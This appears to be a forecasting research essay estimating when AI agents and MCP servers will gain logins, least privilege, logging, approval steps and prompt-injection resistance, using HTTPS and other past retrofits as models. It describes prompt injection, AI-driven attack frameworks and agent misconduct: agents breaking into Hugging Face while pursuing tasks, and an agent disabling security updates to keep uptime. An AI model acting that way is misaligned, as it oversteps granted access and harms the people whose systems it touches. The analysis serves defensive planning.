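A few companies can update much of the agent ecosystem centrally. A developer that hosts a model can replace it for many customers at once, and the makers of popular toolkits can change the default settings for every new project. People also replace agents and their tools quickly, whereas plant owners keep controllers for a decade or more. Insecure agents might therefore go out of use before anyone has to repair them.

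The rapid growth in the number of agents complicates this argument. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw, the open-source assistant they tested, became the sixth most-starred project on GitHub five months after its first release. By then, researchers had recorded over 100 vulnerabilities in it, five of them critical. Marketplaces offered more than a million skills for agents of this kind, and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had documented hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. Researchers had only a few months to find OpenClaw's worst flaws before it became popular, compared with the years they had before the web reached most people.

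Growth in the number of agents can make the protected share rise faster. Suppose the number of agents doubles every year, owners never update or retire one, and from some date every new agent has a certain protection. The protected share after t years is 1 - 2^(-t), which reaches 50% after one year, 75% after two and 90% after about 3.3. A forecaster who looks only at the share would miss that all the old agents are still there, and that each year of delay before the default changes would double their number.

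Agents also tend to gain permissions over time. Besides the procurement agent, the joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describes a customer-support agent whose permissions the system checks only at start-up. An attacker who takes over its scheduling component can reach sensitive account functions, then move on to the agents handling billing and refunds. An agent that was reasonably safe at launch can become dangerous this way without anyone deciding that it should.

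The long tail will mostly be agents that companies build for themselves and that individuals run on their own computers. No vendor can restart them all with a new configuration. Owners also can't work out a fixed list of permissions from the skills they install, because the same skill can lead the model to call different tools depending on the context. Pirch and colleagues write that adding security to an existing agent is difficult and error-prone, so some projects leave the agent unchanged and run it inside a secure wrapper.

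Small websites had a similar problem, and hosting companies solved much of it by turning on HTTPS for their customers. Cloud providers could do the same for agents that run on their servers, at least for logins and isolation. Permissions would be harder, since the right ones depend on what each customer wants the agent to do.

### Which stages of a repair AI shortens

AI may also speed up the retrofit itself, but some stages benefit much more than others:

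| Stage | Effect of AI so far | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws and writing fixes | Much faster | Reviewing the results |
| Testing | Faster where good tests exist | Discovering undocumented behaviour |
| Approval | Little | Someone must answer for a failure |
| Waiting for an outage | Little | The plant has to keep running |
| Coordination | Little | Separate organisations must agree |

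The evidence for the first stage is strong. It includes the AI-assisted rewrites of Bun and GitHub's software and a sharp rise in the number of patches. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), on vendors that now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Horne credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

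The later stages involve decisions about live systems. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that this is why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do. He points out that an attacker's tool gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). A defender often can't tell whether a change has worked, and a bad patch can take down the company's remote access. Chismon writes that to some board members this would look much like a successful attack, except that they could reprimand the defender. A person therefore has to weigh each change and take responsibility for it.

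The slow stages of a repair limit how much time AI can save by speeding up the others. Suppose a repair takes 60 days to write, 30 to test, 30 to approve and 180 to coordinate and install. If AI makes writing and testing ten times faster, those 90 days become 9, but the total falls only from 300 days to 219, or by 27%. Organisations would also have more repairs to approve and install, so those stages might get slower.

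Some of these delays don't apply to agents. A company can usually restart an agent without stopping a production line, and it can try new permissions on a few users first. But a new model may behave differently on tasks unrelated to security, so a careful company will still test it before switching. Coordination also remains slow, as the dispute over how MCP launches local servers showed. AI could have written the code for the proposed fix in minutes, but the fix would have broken every existing local server.

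### Attackers with AI agents

Agents are being repaired while attacks that use AI are rising sharply. As late as 3 November 2026, British officials had not seen attacks increase in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The European Commission was reportedly among the victims.

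CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 30 November, describes tools that let a language model carry out several stages of an intrusion automatically. CISA had already responded to numerous incidents involving these tools at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. According to the FBI, both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the best known of them.

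Neither CISA nor the NCSC has published figures showing how large the rise in AI-driven attacks is. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. The NCSC also finds these tools noisy and easy to detect, so investigators may be recognising a larger share of AI-driven attacks than of those run by people. Even so, two governments independently reported the same change within a week.

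Both agencies stress that attackers are using familiar techniques against familiar weaknesses, but faster and more widely. The NCSC believes that standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything it has seen, so the old repairs are still worth making, and neglecting them has become more dangerous. The NCSC warns that attackers can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected programming interface in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. An MCP server that lets anyone call its tools is one such interface. Obscurity gave small, neglected websites some protection during the move to HTTPS, but it will give the many little-used agents much less.

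Attackers' tools are also likely to improve. On 1 December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) urged all organisations to reconsider their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) explains that two AI models had just solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours.

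Such pressure could speed up repairs by persuading managers to pay for them, or slow them by keeping security staff busy with emergencies. The surge in patches supports the first possibility. In support of the second, BNN Bloomberg's *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that security companies don't have enough capacity for everyone who needs help, though Kobie's *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (2026) notes that not all companies agree. Sabin's *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (2026) describes defenders struggling with attacks, newly found vulnerabilities and false alarms all at once.

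Suppose a ten-person security team has 400 working hours a week. It spends 100 on incidents and 250 on patches, which leaves 50 for projects such as reviewing the permissions of the company's agents. If incidents double, the team has only 200 hours left for 250 hours of patching. The patching backlog grows by 50 hours a week, and nobody reviews the agents' permissions, even though the threat to agents has increased.

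Both effects are probably real, but they affect different organisations. Attacks are likely to speed up a large software maker's work, because it can hire engineers and use AI to write fixes. A small company or a city government has to install those fixes with the staff it already has. Microsoft's response to the Code Red worm and the slow response of small water utilities to attacks both fit this pattern. AI-driven attacks may therefore lead software makers to change default settings sooner, while the slowest organisations take even longer to catch up.

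Defenders will eventually automate more of their own work. Chismon recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and judging each further step by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. But Chismon warns organisations not to wait for AI-run defence, because making it safe is still an unsolved problem.

### Agents on the six conditions

Agents do fairly well on the conditions that seemed to speed up HTTPS, but the scores depend on who runs the agent:

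| Condition | Agents from a large provider | Custom and self-run agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, automatic fix | Partly: better models and logins, but not permissions | Mostly no |
| A few firms can change the default | Yes | Only for new projects |
| Benefit beyond security | Mixed | Mixed |
| Legal or purchasing mandate | Few specific rules yet | Few specific rules yet |
| Public incident | Yes | Yes |
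| Low cost of interruption | Usually | Depends on the agent's job |

Agents from a large provider therefore resemble HTTPS after 2015, while custom agents are closer to old C code, which each owner has to repair separately.

Whether securing agents brings benefits beyond security is the hardest condition to score. Tight permissions and approval steps remove some of the convenience that people buy an agent for. But permissions that stop an attacker from using an agent to delete a database also stop the agent from deleting it by mistake, and a company may trust a well-contained agent with more valuable work. These benefits could give agent security a commercial appeal that patching a pump controller never had. So far, they have not stopped organisations from relaxing human approval.

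#### What binds and what only advises

The most detailed official advice is the joint guidance that CISA (2026) released in May 2026 with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. ASIS, an association for security professionals, quotes the guidance's closing advice to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. The guidance is not binding, and organisations that let agents write to email and code repositories already give them more access than the agencies recommend.

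Standards could make such advice easier to follow and enforce. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell, lists NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative and US procurement requirements among several developments that should raise what regulators and customers expect. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, but a law or a government contract can make them compulsory. Private contracts can also make standards compulsory, as the payment-card rules did for HTTPS.

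The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is binding on makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it requires them to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026 and to meet its main security requirements from 11 December 2027. Makers who break those requirements risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act was not written with agents in mind, and its effect on them is uncertain. It should cover an agent that a company sells as a program to install. It largely excludes services that run only on the provider's servers and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, so many of the most widely used agents, and many of the least controlled, may not be covered. The Act also bars makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. Regulators will have to decide how that applies to prompt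 injection, which is well known and has no complete fix.

The United States has no comparable law for agents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it quickly, it would have little direct effect before the second half of 2028.

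#### Hijacked agents and agents that misbehave

In the Hugging Face break-in, the most prominent public incident so far, OpenAI's agents did harm while pursuing the tasks they had been given. This was not a prompt injection, in which a hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions. The joint guidance covers both dangers. In one of its examples of misconduct, an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they cause restarts.

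Some protections help whether an agent is following an attacker's instruction or its own bad plan. These include logs, approval steps and limits on which computers the agent can contact. But training a model to ignore instructions in emails does nothing about a harmful plan that it forms by itself, and a login won't stop an agent that has valid credentials. An incident of agent misconduct may therefore lead companies to spend more on containment and monitoring without making their models any harder to hijack.

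Legal action has so far focused on the developers. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI*). The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations and has reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Neither the lawsuit nor the inquiry has yet set a security requirement for other developers.

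Both could still change incentives before they end. The comparison of British and American banks suggests that AI developers may become more careful if courts make them pay for the harm their agents cause. This would mainly affect the few companies that build the models, which are also the ones that can change the defaults. It is less clear who would pay if an attacker hijacked an agent that a customer had built on one of those models and given too many permissions. The developer could blame the customer's settings, and the customer could blame the model for following the attacker's instructions. Until courts or contracts settle who pays, each has a reason to leave the expensive part of the repair to the other.

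## Making the forecast, with numbers

Around the end of 2030, 90% of the MCP servers that need a login will probably have one, and around 2035, 90% of agents will probably have tight permissions. These dates and the others below are original estimates from December 2026 unless the text credits a source. Each estimate is the share of systems already protected, projected forward at the speed of the closest past case. It is then adjusted for what is different about agents, and its range is widened because three cases are too few to show how much retrofits vary.

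### Authentication at HTTPS speeds

The closest precedent for adding authentication is the spread of HTTPS after free certificates arrived. Both add a known, cheap protection to servers run by many different people, and a hosting company can switch either one on for its customers. HTTPS took between 4.9 years (Chrome on Android in a fast year) and about 8 years (Firefox) to go from 10% to 90% of page loads.

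If 10% of remote MCP servers required a credential in December 2026, the share would reach 90% after 4.9 to 8.0 years, between late 2031 and the end of 2034. Starting at 10% would be about right if we counted only OAuth and relied on Padilla, who found it on 8% of audited servers. But in by far the largest count, about 60% of servers required some kind of credential.

A higher start skips the early part of the curve. If T is the 10-to-90 time and f is the starting share, the time left until 90% is:

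t = (T/4.39) × (2.197 - ln(f/(1 - f)))

With f at 60%, the logarithm is 0.405 and t is 0.41T. That gives 2.0 years at the faster speed and 3.3 years at the slower one, so the share would reach 90% between the end of 2028 and early 2030.

The newest count suggests a somewhat lower starting figure. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that 53% of 8,774 remote servers had no authentication, so 47% had some. But 60% is still the better central figure, because this source is an engineer's own blog and its sample is far smaller than the largest count's.

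### How much time AI saves

AI speeds up the engineering in a repair much more than the approval and coordination. If engineering is a share a of the work and AI makes it s times faster, the new time is:

T(1 - a + a/s)

In the 300-day repair described earlier, writing and testing took 90 days, so a was 0.3. With s = 10, the formula gives 0.73T. The time to go from 10% to 90% then falls to between 3.6 and 5.8 years.

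| Share in December 2026 | 90% at HTTPS speeds | 90% with AI (a = 0.3, s = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Late 2031 to end of 2034 | Mid-2030 to late 2032 |
| 33% | Early 2030 to early 2032 | Spring 2029 to late 2030 |
| 50% | Mid-2029 to end of 2030 | Autumn 2028 to late 2029 |
| 60% | End of 2028 to early 2030 | Mid-2028 to spring 2029 |

The result depends much more on a, the share of the original time spent on engineering, than on s, the number of times faster AI makes that engineering. If a is 0.3, a repair would still take 70% of the original time even if AI made the engineering instant. If a were 0.6, tenfold faster engineering would cut the time to 46%. Nobody has measured a for agent security, so 0.3 is an assumption.

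A value of 10 for s is generous for most organisations. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses a similar quantity, coding uplift, but defines it as the speed-up for software engineers at leading AI companies, and a business with one overworked administrator will gain less than those companies do.

AI can also lengthen the repair. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* that coding agents install deprecated MCP servers because these appear in their training data, and that nobody is patching the servers' serious flaws. If such additions to the long tail made T 37% longer, they would cancel the whole saving in the table.

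### Whether the push for logins has begun

All the dates in the table assume that the share is already rising as fast as HTTPS adoption did, and the evidence for that is poor. In a study published in May 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that 59% of servers required a credential, and Pouryousef and colleagues found 61% in November. If these counts covered the same population six months apart, the share would not reach 90% until about the end of 2038. The studies used different methods, so comparing them can't establish a trend, but it doesn't show rapid growth either.

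Fast growth in the number of servers could explain why the share requiring a login has stayed flat. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. When most servers are new, the overall share stays close to the share among new ones. If 60% of new servers require a login, the overall share stays near 60% however fast MCP grows.

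The same growth would make a change of default very powerful. Suppose the number of servers doubles every year, none retire, and from some date 95% of new ones require a login. After t years the protected share is:

0.95 - 0.35 × 2^(-t)

It reaches 90% after 2.8 years. If the number of servers quadrupled every year, as downloads did, it would reach 90% after 1.4 years. The number of servers has probably grown more slowly, since automated systems can download the same kit many times.

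The companies that host these servers could change this default. Padilla lists Vercel, Railway, Fly.io, Render and Hugging Face Spaces as common hosts, and none of them requires a platform-level login. Smithery does, and Sohail found no server there that let anyone list its tools without logging in.

The forecast therefore has to allow for a delay before the push begins. If it begins at the end of 2028, every date in the table becomes two years later. Starting from 60% and with AI's help, the push would then reach 90% between mid-2030 and spring 2031. The median of late 2030 is based on that range.

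Some servers are rightly public, so the forecast counts only those that hold private data or can change something. If 15% of all servers are rightly public and require no credential, 71% of the rest already require one. That would shorten the wait by half a year to a year, but nobody has measured how many servers are rightly public.

The range must also be wider than the two HTTPS speeds alone would give. For other repairs, the calculated time to go from 10% to 90% adoption ranges from 2.3 years, based on the early pace of post-quantum encryption, to 33 years for slowly replaced industrial equipment. Starting from 60%, adoption at those speeds would reach 90% between late 2027 and mid-2040. A reasonable 80% range is mid-2028 to 2038, with a 10% chance on either side.

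#### Logins without serious flaws

A login that works properly will take longer. All 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had flaws, mostly in dynamic client registration, which lets any program sign itself up. In its July 2026 release notes, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project deprecates that method and says a future version will remove it. The project also requires an agent's software to check which login service issued a response before acting on it.

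The spread of this revision provides a check that doesn't depend on HTTPS. In the official-registry panel, 27% of servers supported it by November 2026, and between 2.7% and 6.4% of the older servers were adding it each month. At those rates, support would reach 90% of servers between spring 2029 and the end of 2032. Supporting the revision doesn't guarantee a sound login, and some owners will never upgrade. A rough median estimate for when 90% of the servers that need sound logins will have them is 2033, with an 80% range of 2029 to 2045.

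### Permissions and isolation

Memory-safe code is the closest case for permissions, because each team has to do work that depends on what its own software is for. About 20% of agents probably have least privilege now. At Android's pace, which implied 9.5 years to go from 10% to 90%, going from 20% to 90% takes 7.7 years, or 5.7 with the same AI adjustment. The unadjusted time is 9.5 years if the true starting share is 10%, and 6.6 years if it is 30%.

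We can't start counting the years yet, because applying tight permissions still takes a specialist. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Simon Willison (2026) is fairly optimistic about isolation. Willison thinks containers and similar techniques already provide the pieces, solving the problem has real commercial value, and the missing part is making them easy to use. Free automated certificates came fifteen years after the HTTPS specification, but far more money and engineering effort is going into agents.

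If the fix takes two to three years to become cheap, the median forecast for 90% of agents having least privilege is 2035, with an 80% range of 2030 to 2050. On the same assumptions, half of agents would have it by 2031. The range extends as late as 2050 because most agents, unlike Android, don't have a single rich owner, and because some customers will always prefer an agent that can do everything.

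### Logging and human approval

Logging resembles HTTPS after 2015, because the technique is familiar and a platform can record actions for all its customers. At the speeds HTTPS spread, logging would go from 40% to 90% in 2.9 to 4.7 years, or 2.1 to 3.5 with AI. But outsiders can't check whether a company keeps good logs the way they can check whether a website uses HTTPS, so nobody can apply the kind of pressure that browsers did. Adding about a year for this gives a median of 2031 and an 80% range of 2028 to 2040.

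Human approval doesn't fit an adoption curve, because its coverage seems to be falling. Coverage may recover for a few dangerous actions as asking for approval becomes easier. The July 2026 version of MCP lets a server pause during a call to request confirmation. The database company Supabase plans to use this before an agent creates a project that costs money or runs a query that deletes data.

A very rough estimate is that half of agents able to make payments or delete data will have an enforced approval step by 2031. There is perhaps a one-in-four chance that they never will, because companies may decide that automatic checks are good enough.

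### Agents in industrial settings

An agent built into plant equipment may stay in use as long as the equipment does. Suppose that from the start of 2030 every new device with a built-in agent has enforced limits on what the agent can do. If all devices last exactly ten years, 90% of those in use will have the limits by 2039. If owners instead replace a constant fraction each year and the average lifetime is 15 years, reaching 90% will take until 2064.

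The median forecast is 2045, with an 80% range of 2036 to 2065. AI makes little difference here because most of the time is spent waiting to replace equipment. If engineering takes a tenth of the total time (a = 0.1), doing it ten times faster saves only 9%.

This estimate doesn't apply to an agent that runs on an ordinary server and only reads data from a plant, because its owner can update it like any other agent. For other agents, adding a compensating control is much faster than replacement, and a plant can refuse to let an agent send commands.

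### Model resistance

An adoption curve describes how fast people take up something that already exists. Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so there is no initial share of adopters to start the curve from, and finding a fix could take longer than adopting it.

Even a 0.1% attack success rate could let a persistent attacker through, so extrapolating from falling rates may not show when agents will be secure. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model withstood 99.99% of direct injections but only 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material the agent reads (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the 2.87% failure rate for indirect injections halved every year, it would reach 0.1% in the second half of 2031.

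A more useful forecast is conditional on a developer releasing a model that withstands hundreds of attempts by attackers who adapt to its defences, on tasks that mix private data with untrusted text. The nearest precedent for its spread is post-quantum encryption in browsers, where a few companies updated most users and adoption took between 2.3 and about 5 years to go from 10% to 90%. If such models took up to a year to reach 10% of agent activity and then spread at a similar rate, they would handle 90% about three to six years after the first release. The share of systems using them would lag behind their share of activity, since many owners will keep old or cheap models.

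There is perhaps a 40% chance that such a fix will exist by the end of 2030. Before the end of 2025, traders in a play-money prediction market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, were more optimistic. They were betting on when a leading model with downloadable weights would withstand both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules) about as reliably as Linux or Chrome withstands attacks today.

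The market put the probability at 51% by January 2027 and 83% by January 2030. Only seven people had traded, and the 51% now looks far too high, because some persistent attacks still succeed against even the best closed models.

### The forecast by layer

| Layer | Closest past case | Starting share | Median for 90% | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication: a credential where one is needed | HTTPS after 2015 | 60% | Late 2030 | Mid-2028 to 2038 |
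| Authentication: no serious flaw | None; MCP's own upgrades | Unknown | 2033 | 2029 to 2045 |
| Permissions and isolation | Memory-safe code | 20% | 2035 | 2030 to 2050 |
| Logging | HTTPS after 2015 | 40% | 2031 | 2028 to 2040 |
| Human approval | None | Unknown | No estimate | – |
| Model resistance | Post-quantum encryption, once a fix exists | None | 4 years after a fix | 2 to 10 years after a fix |
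| Agents built into industrial equipment | Industrial controllers | Near zero | 2045 | 2036 to 2065 |

The ranges are judgements, and they assume that people still approve and coordinate most repairs.

### Published forecasts

Most published forecasts predict incidents or spending, not the share of agents with a given protection. In April 2026, the research firm Gartner predicted that 25% of companies' generative AI applications would have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, up from 9% in 2025. In March 2026, it predicted that custom-built AI applications would take up half of all incident response work by 2028. Intelligent CXO's *By 2028, a quarter of enterprise breaches will be traced back* (2024) reported an older Gartner prediction that a quarter of company breaches in 2028 would result from the abuse of AI agents.

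The number of incidents could rise even if protection spreads. Gartner (2026) also predicts that the average Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. With ten thousand times as many agents, a company could cut incidents per agent by a factor of a thousand and still have ten times as many incidents.

In August 2026, Gartner made a more relevant forecast, that weak access controls and prompt injection will account for over half of successful attacks on agents by 2029. This fits a forecast in which permissions and model resistance mature last, but their share could be that high even if attacks of every kind became rare.

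Adoption forecasts mostly count purchases. Security Point Break (2026) reports that Gartner expects more than half of companies to adopt dedicated AI security platforms by 2028. That is compatible with the estimate that half of agents will have full logs before the end of 2027, but a company can buy a platform and connect only some of its agents. Gartner (2025) expected "guardian agents", which monitor other agents, to take 10–15% of the market for agents by 2030, but market share doesn't measure the share of agents being monitored.

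One forecast can already be compared with a real event. In Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), 14 forecasters gave a median date of July 2028 for an AI gaining unauthorised access to systems outside its designated environment, and a 25% chance that it would happen before January 2027. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If that break-in meets the question's terms, it happened at a time by which the forecasters had given it less than a 25% chance.

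No published forecast found so far gives a date by which most deployed agents will have a specific protection. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) covers the related subject of how well the leading AI companies protect their models and research secrets from theft.

### If AI research accelerates sharply

The forecast could become obsolete within a year or two. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before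 2028.

The group has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. Then in August 2026, the acceleration they now infer for November had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive model.

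Other observers disagree widely. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expects very rapid progress very soon; the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030; and many sceptics.

Past durations would be a poor guide in such a world, because they mostly measure how long people take to notice a problem, find money, test a change and agree on it. If AI did all of this, a would be 1 and the formula would give T/s. An eight-year repair would then take ten months if s were 10, compared with 5.8 years when a is 0.3. The systems being counted might not last either, since AI developers could replace MCP with something else and make its logins irrelevant.

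Acceleration would not necessarily make agents safer sooner. Attackers would have the same tools, and companies might deploy new agents faster than anyone could secure them. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to align a system that can replace their researchers. If so, the worst danger could come from what agents themselves choose to do, which resistance to hijacking wouldn't prevent.

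A forecaster can treat acceleration as a separate case with its own probability. Suppose acceleration has a one-in-three chance of happening, and the chance of reaching 90% authentication by the end of 2028 is 50% with it and 15% without it. The combined chance is (1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 15%), or about 27%. The main difficulty with this case is that the 50% is little more than a guess.

### Common errors

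Measuring a past retrofit from the wrong date can move a forecast by more than a decade. MCP adopted OAuth in March 2025. HTTPS took about 26 years to go from its specification to Chrome's warning for all users, and adding that to March 2025 gives 2051. Counting only the 11 years between the arrival of free certificates and that warning gives 2036.

The start is also ambiguous because the fix keeps changing. Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that any server built in the first year probably relies on assumptions that MCP has since dropped. So a forecaster should name the version of the rules a server has to meet.

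Another error is to count policies as practice. A forecaster who treated the EMA survey's 94% confidence figure as a measure of coverage would conclude that the repair was finished. Even a forecaster who used the 33% of organisations that reported least privilege would move the unadjusted permissions date about 1.4 years earlier if they didn't adjust for agents those organisations had missed.

Extrapolating from the best-run firm has a similar effect. Post-quantum encryption, for example, is far more common in browsers than on the servers behind Cloudflare. In *ICLR 2025 Prompt Injection Poll*, Jagielski (2025) asked 22 researchers for the worst outcome they expected from prompt injection that year. Jagielski points out that if only one system has a solution, the worst attack will happen on a different one. A forecaster can therefore learn little from the leading developer's progress about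 when the most exposed agents will be safe.

### Five signs to watch

| Sign | Date | Shorten the forecast if | Lengthen it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of remote MCP servers that require a credential, in a count of over 100,000 | December 2027 | Above 79% | Below 65% |
| Hosts that require a login by default on new MCP servers, among the five Padilla lists | December 2027 | At least two | None |
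| Removal of dynamic client registration from MCP | July 2027 to December 2028 | Removed by the end of 2027 | Still present at the end of 2028 |
| Share of agents with least privilege, from inspection instead of a survey | December 2028 | Above 40% | Below 15% |
| Success of adaptive attackers within 200 attempts, across several developers' models | December 2028 | Below 1% | Above 20% |

The thresholds for the server count come from the HTTPS curves. Starting from 60%, the slower curve reaches 72% after a year and the faster one reaches 79%. A result below 65% would suggest that the push still hadn't begun, and would justify moving the authentication median at least a year later.

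MCP's new policy gives developers at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, so dynamic client registration should last until at least July 2027. Its removal would affect the forecast for sound logins but not the one for logins in general. An attack success rate below 1% would start the period covered by the conditional forecast for model resistance. A rate above 20% would be a reason to lower the estimated chance of a fix by the end of 2030 from 40% to 20%.

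The hosts' default deserves the most weight of the five because it would change the share among new servers before any census could detect the effect. It is also the easiest to check, since anyone can put a test server on each platform and see whether a stranger can list its tools.
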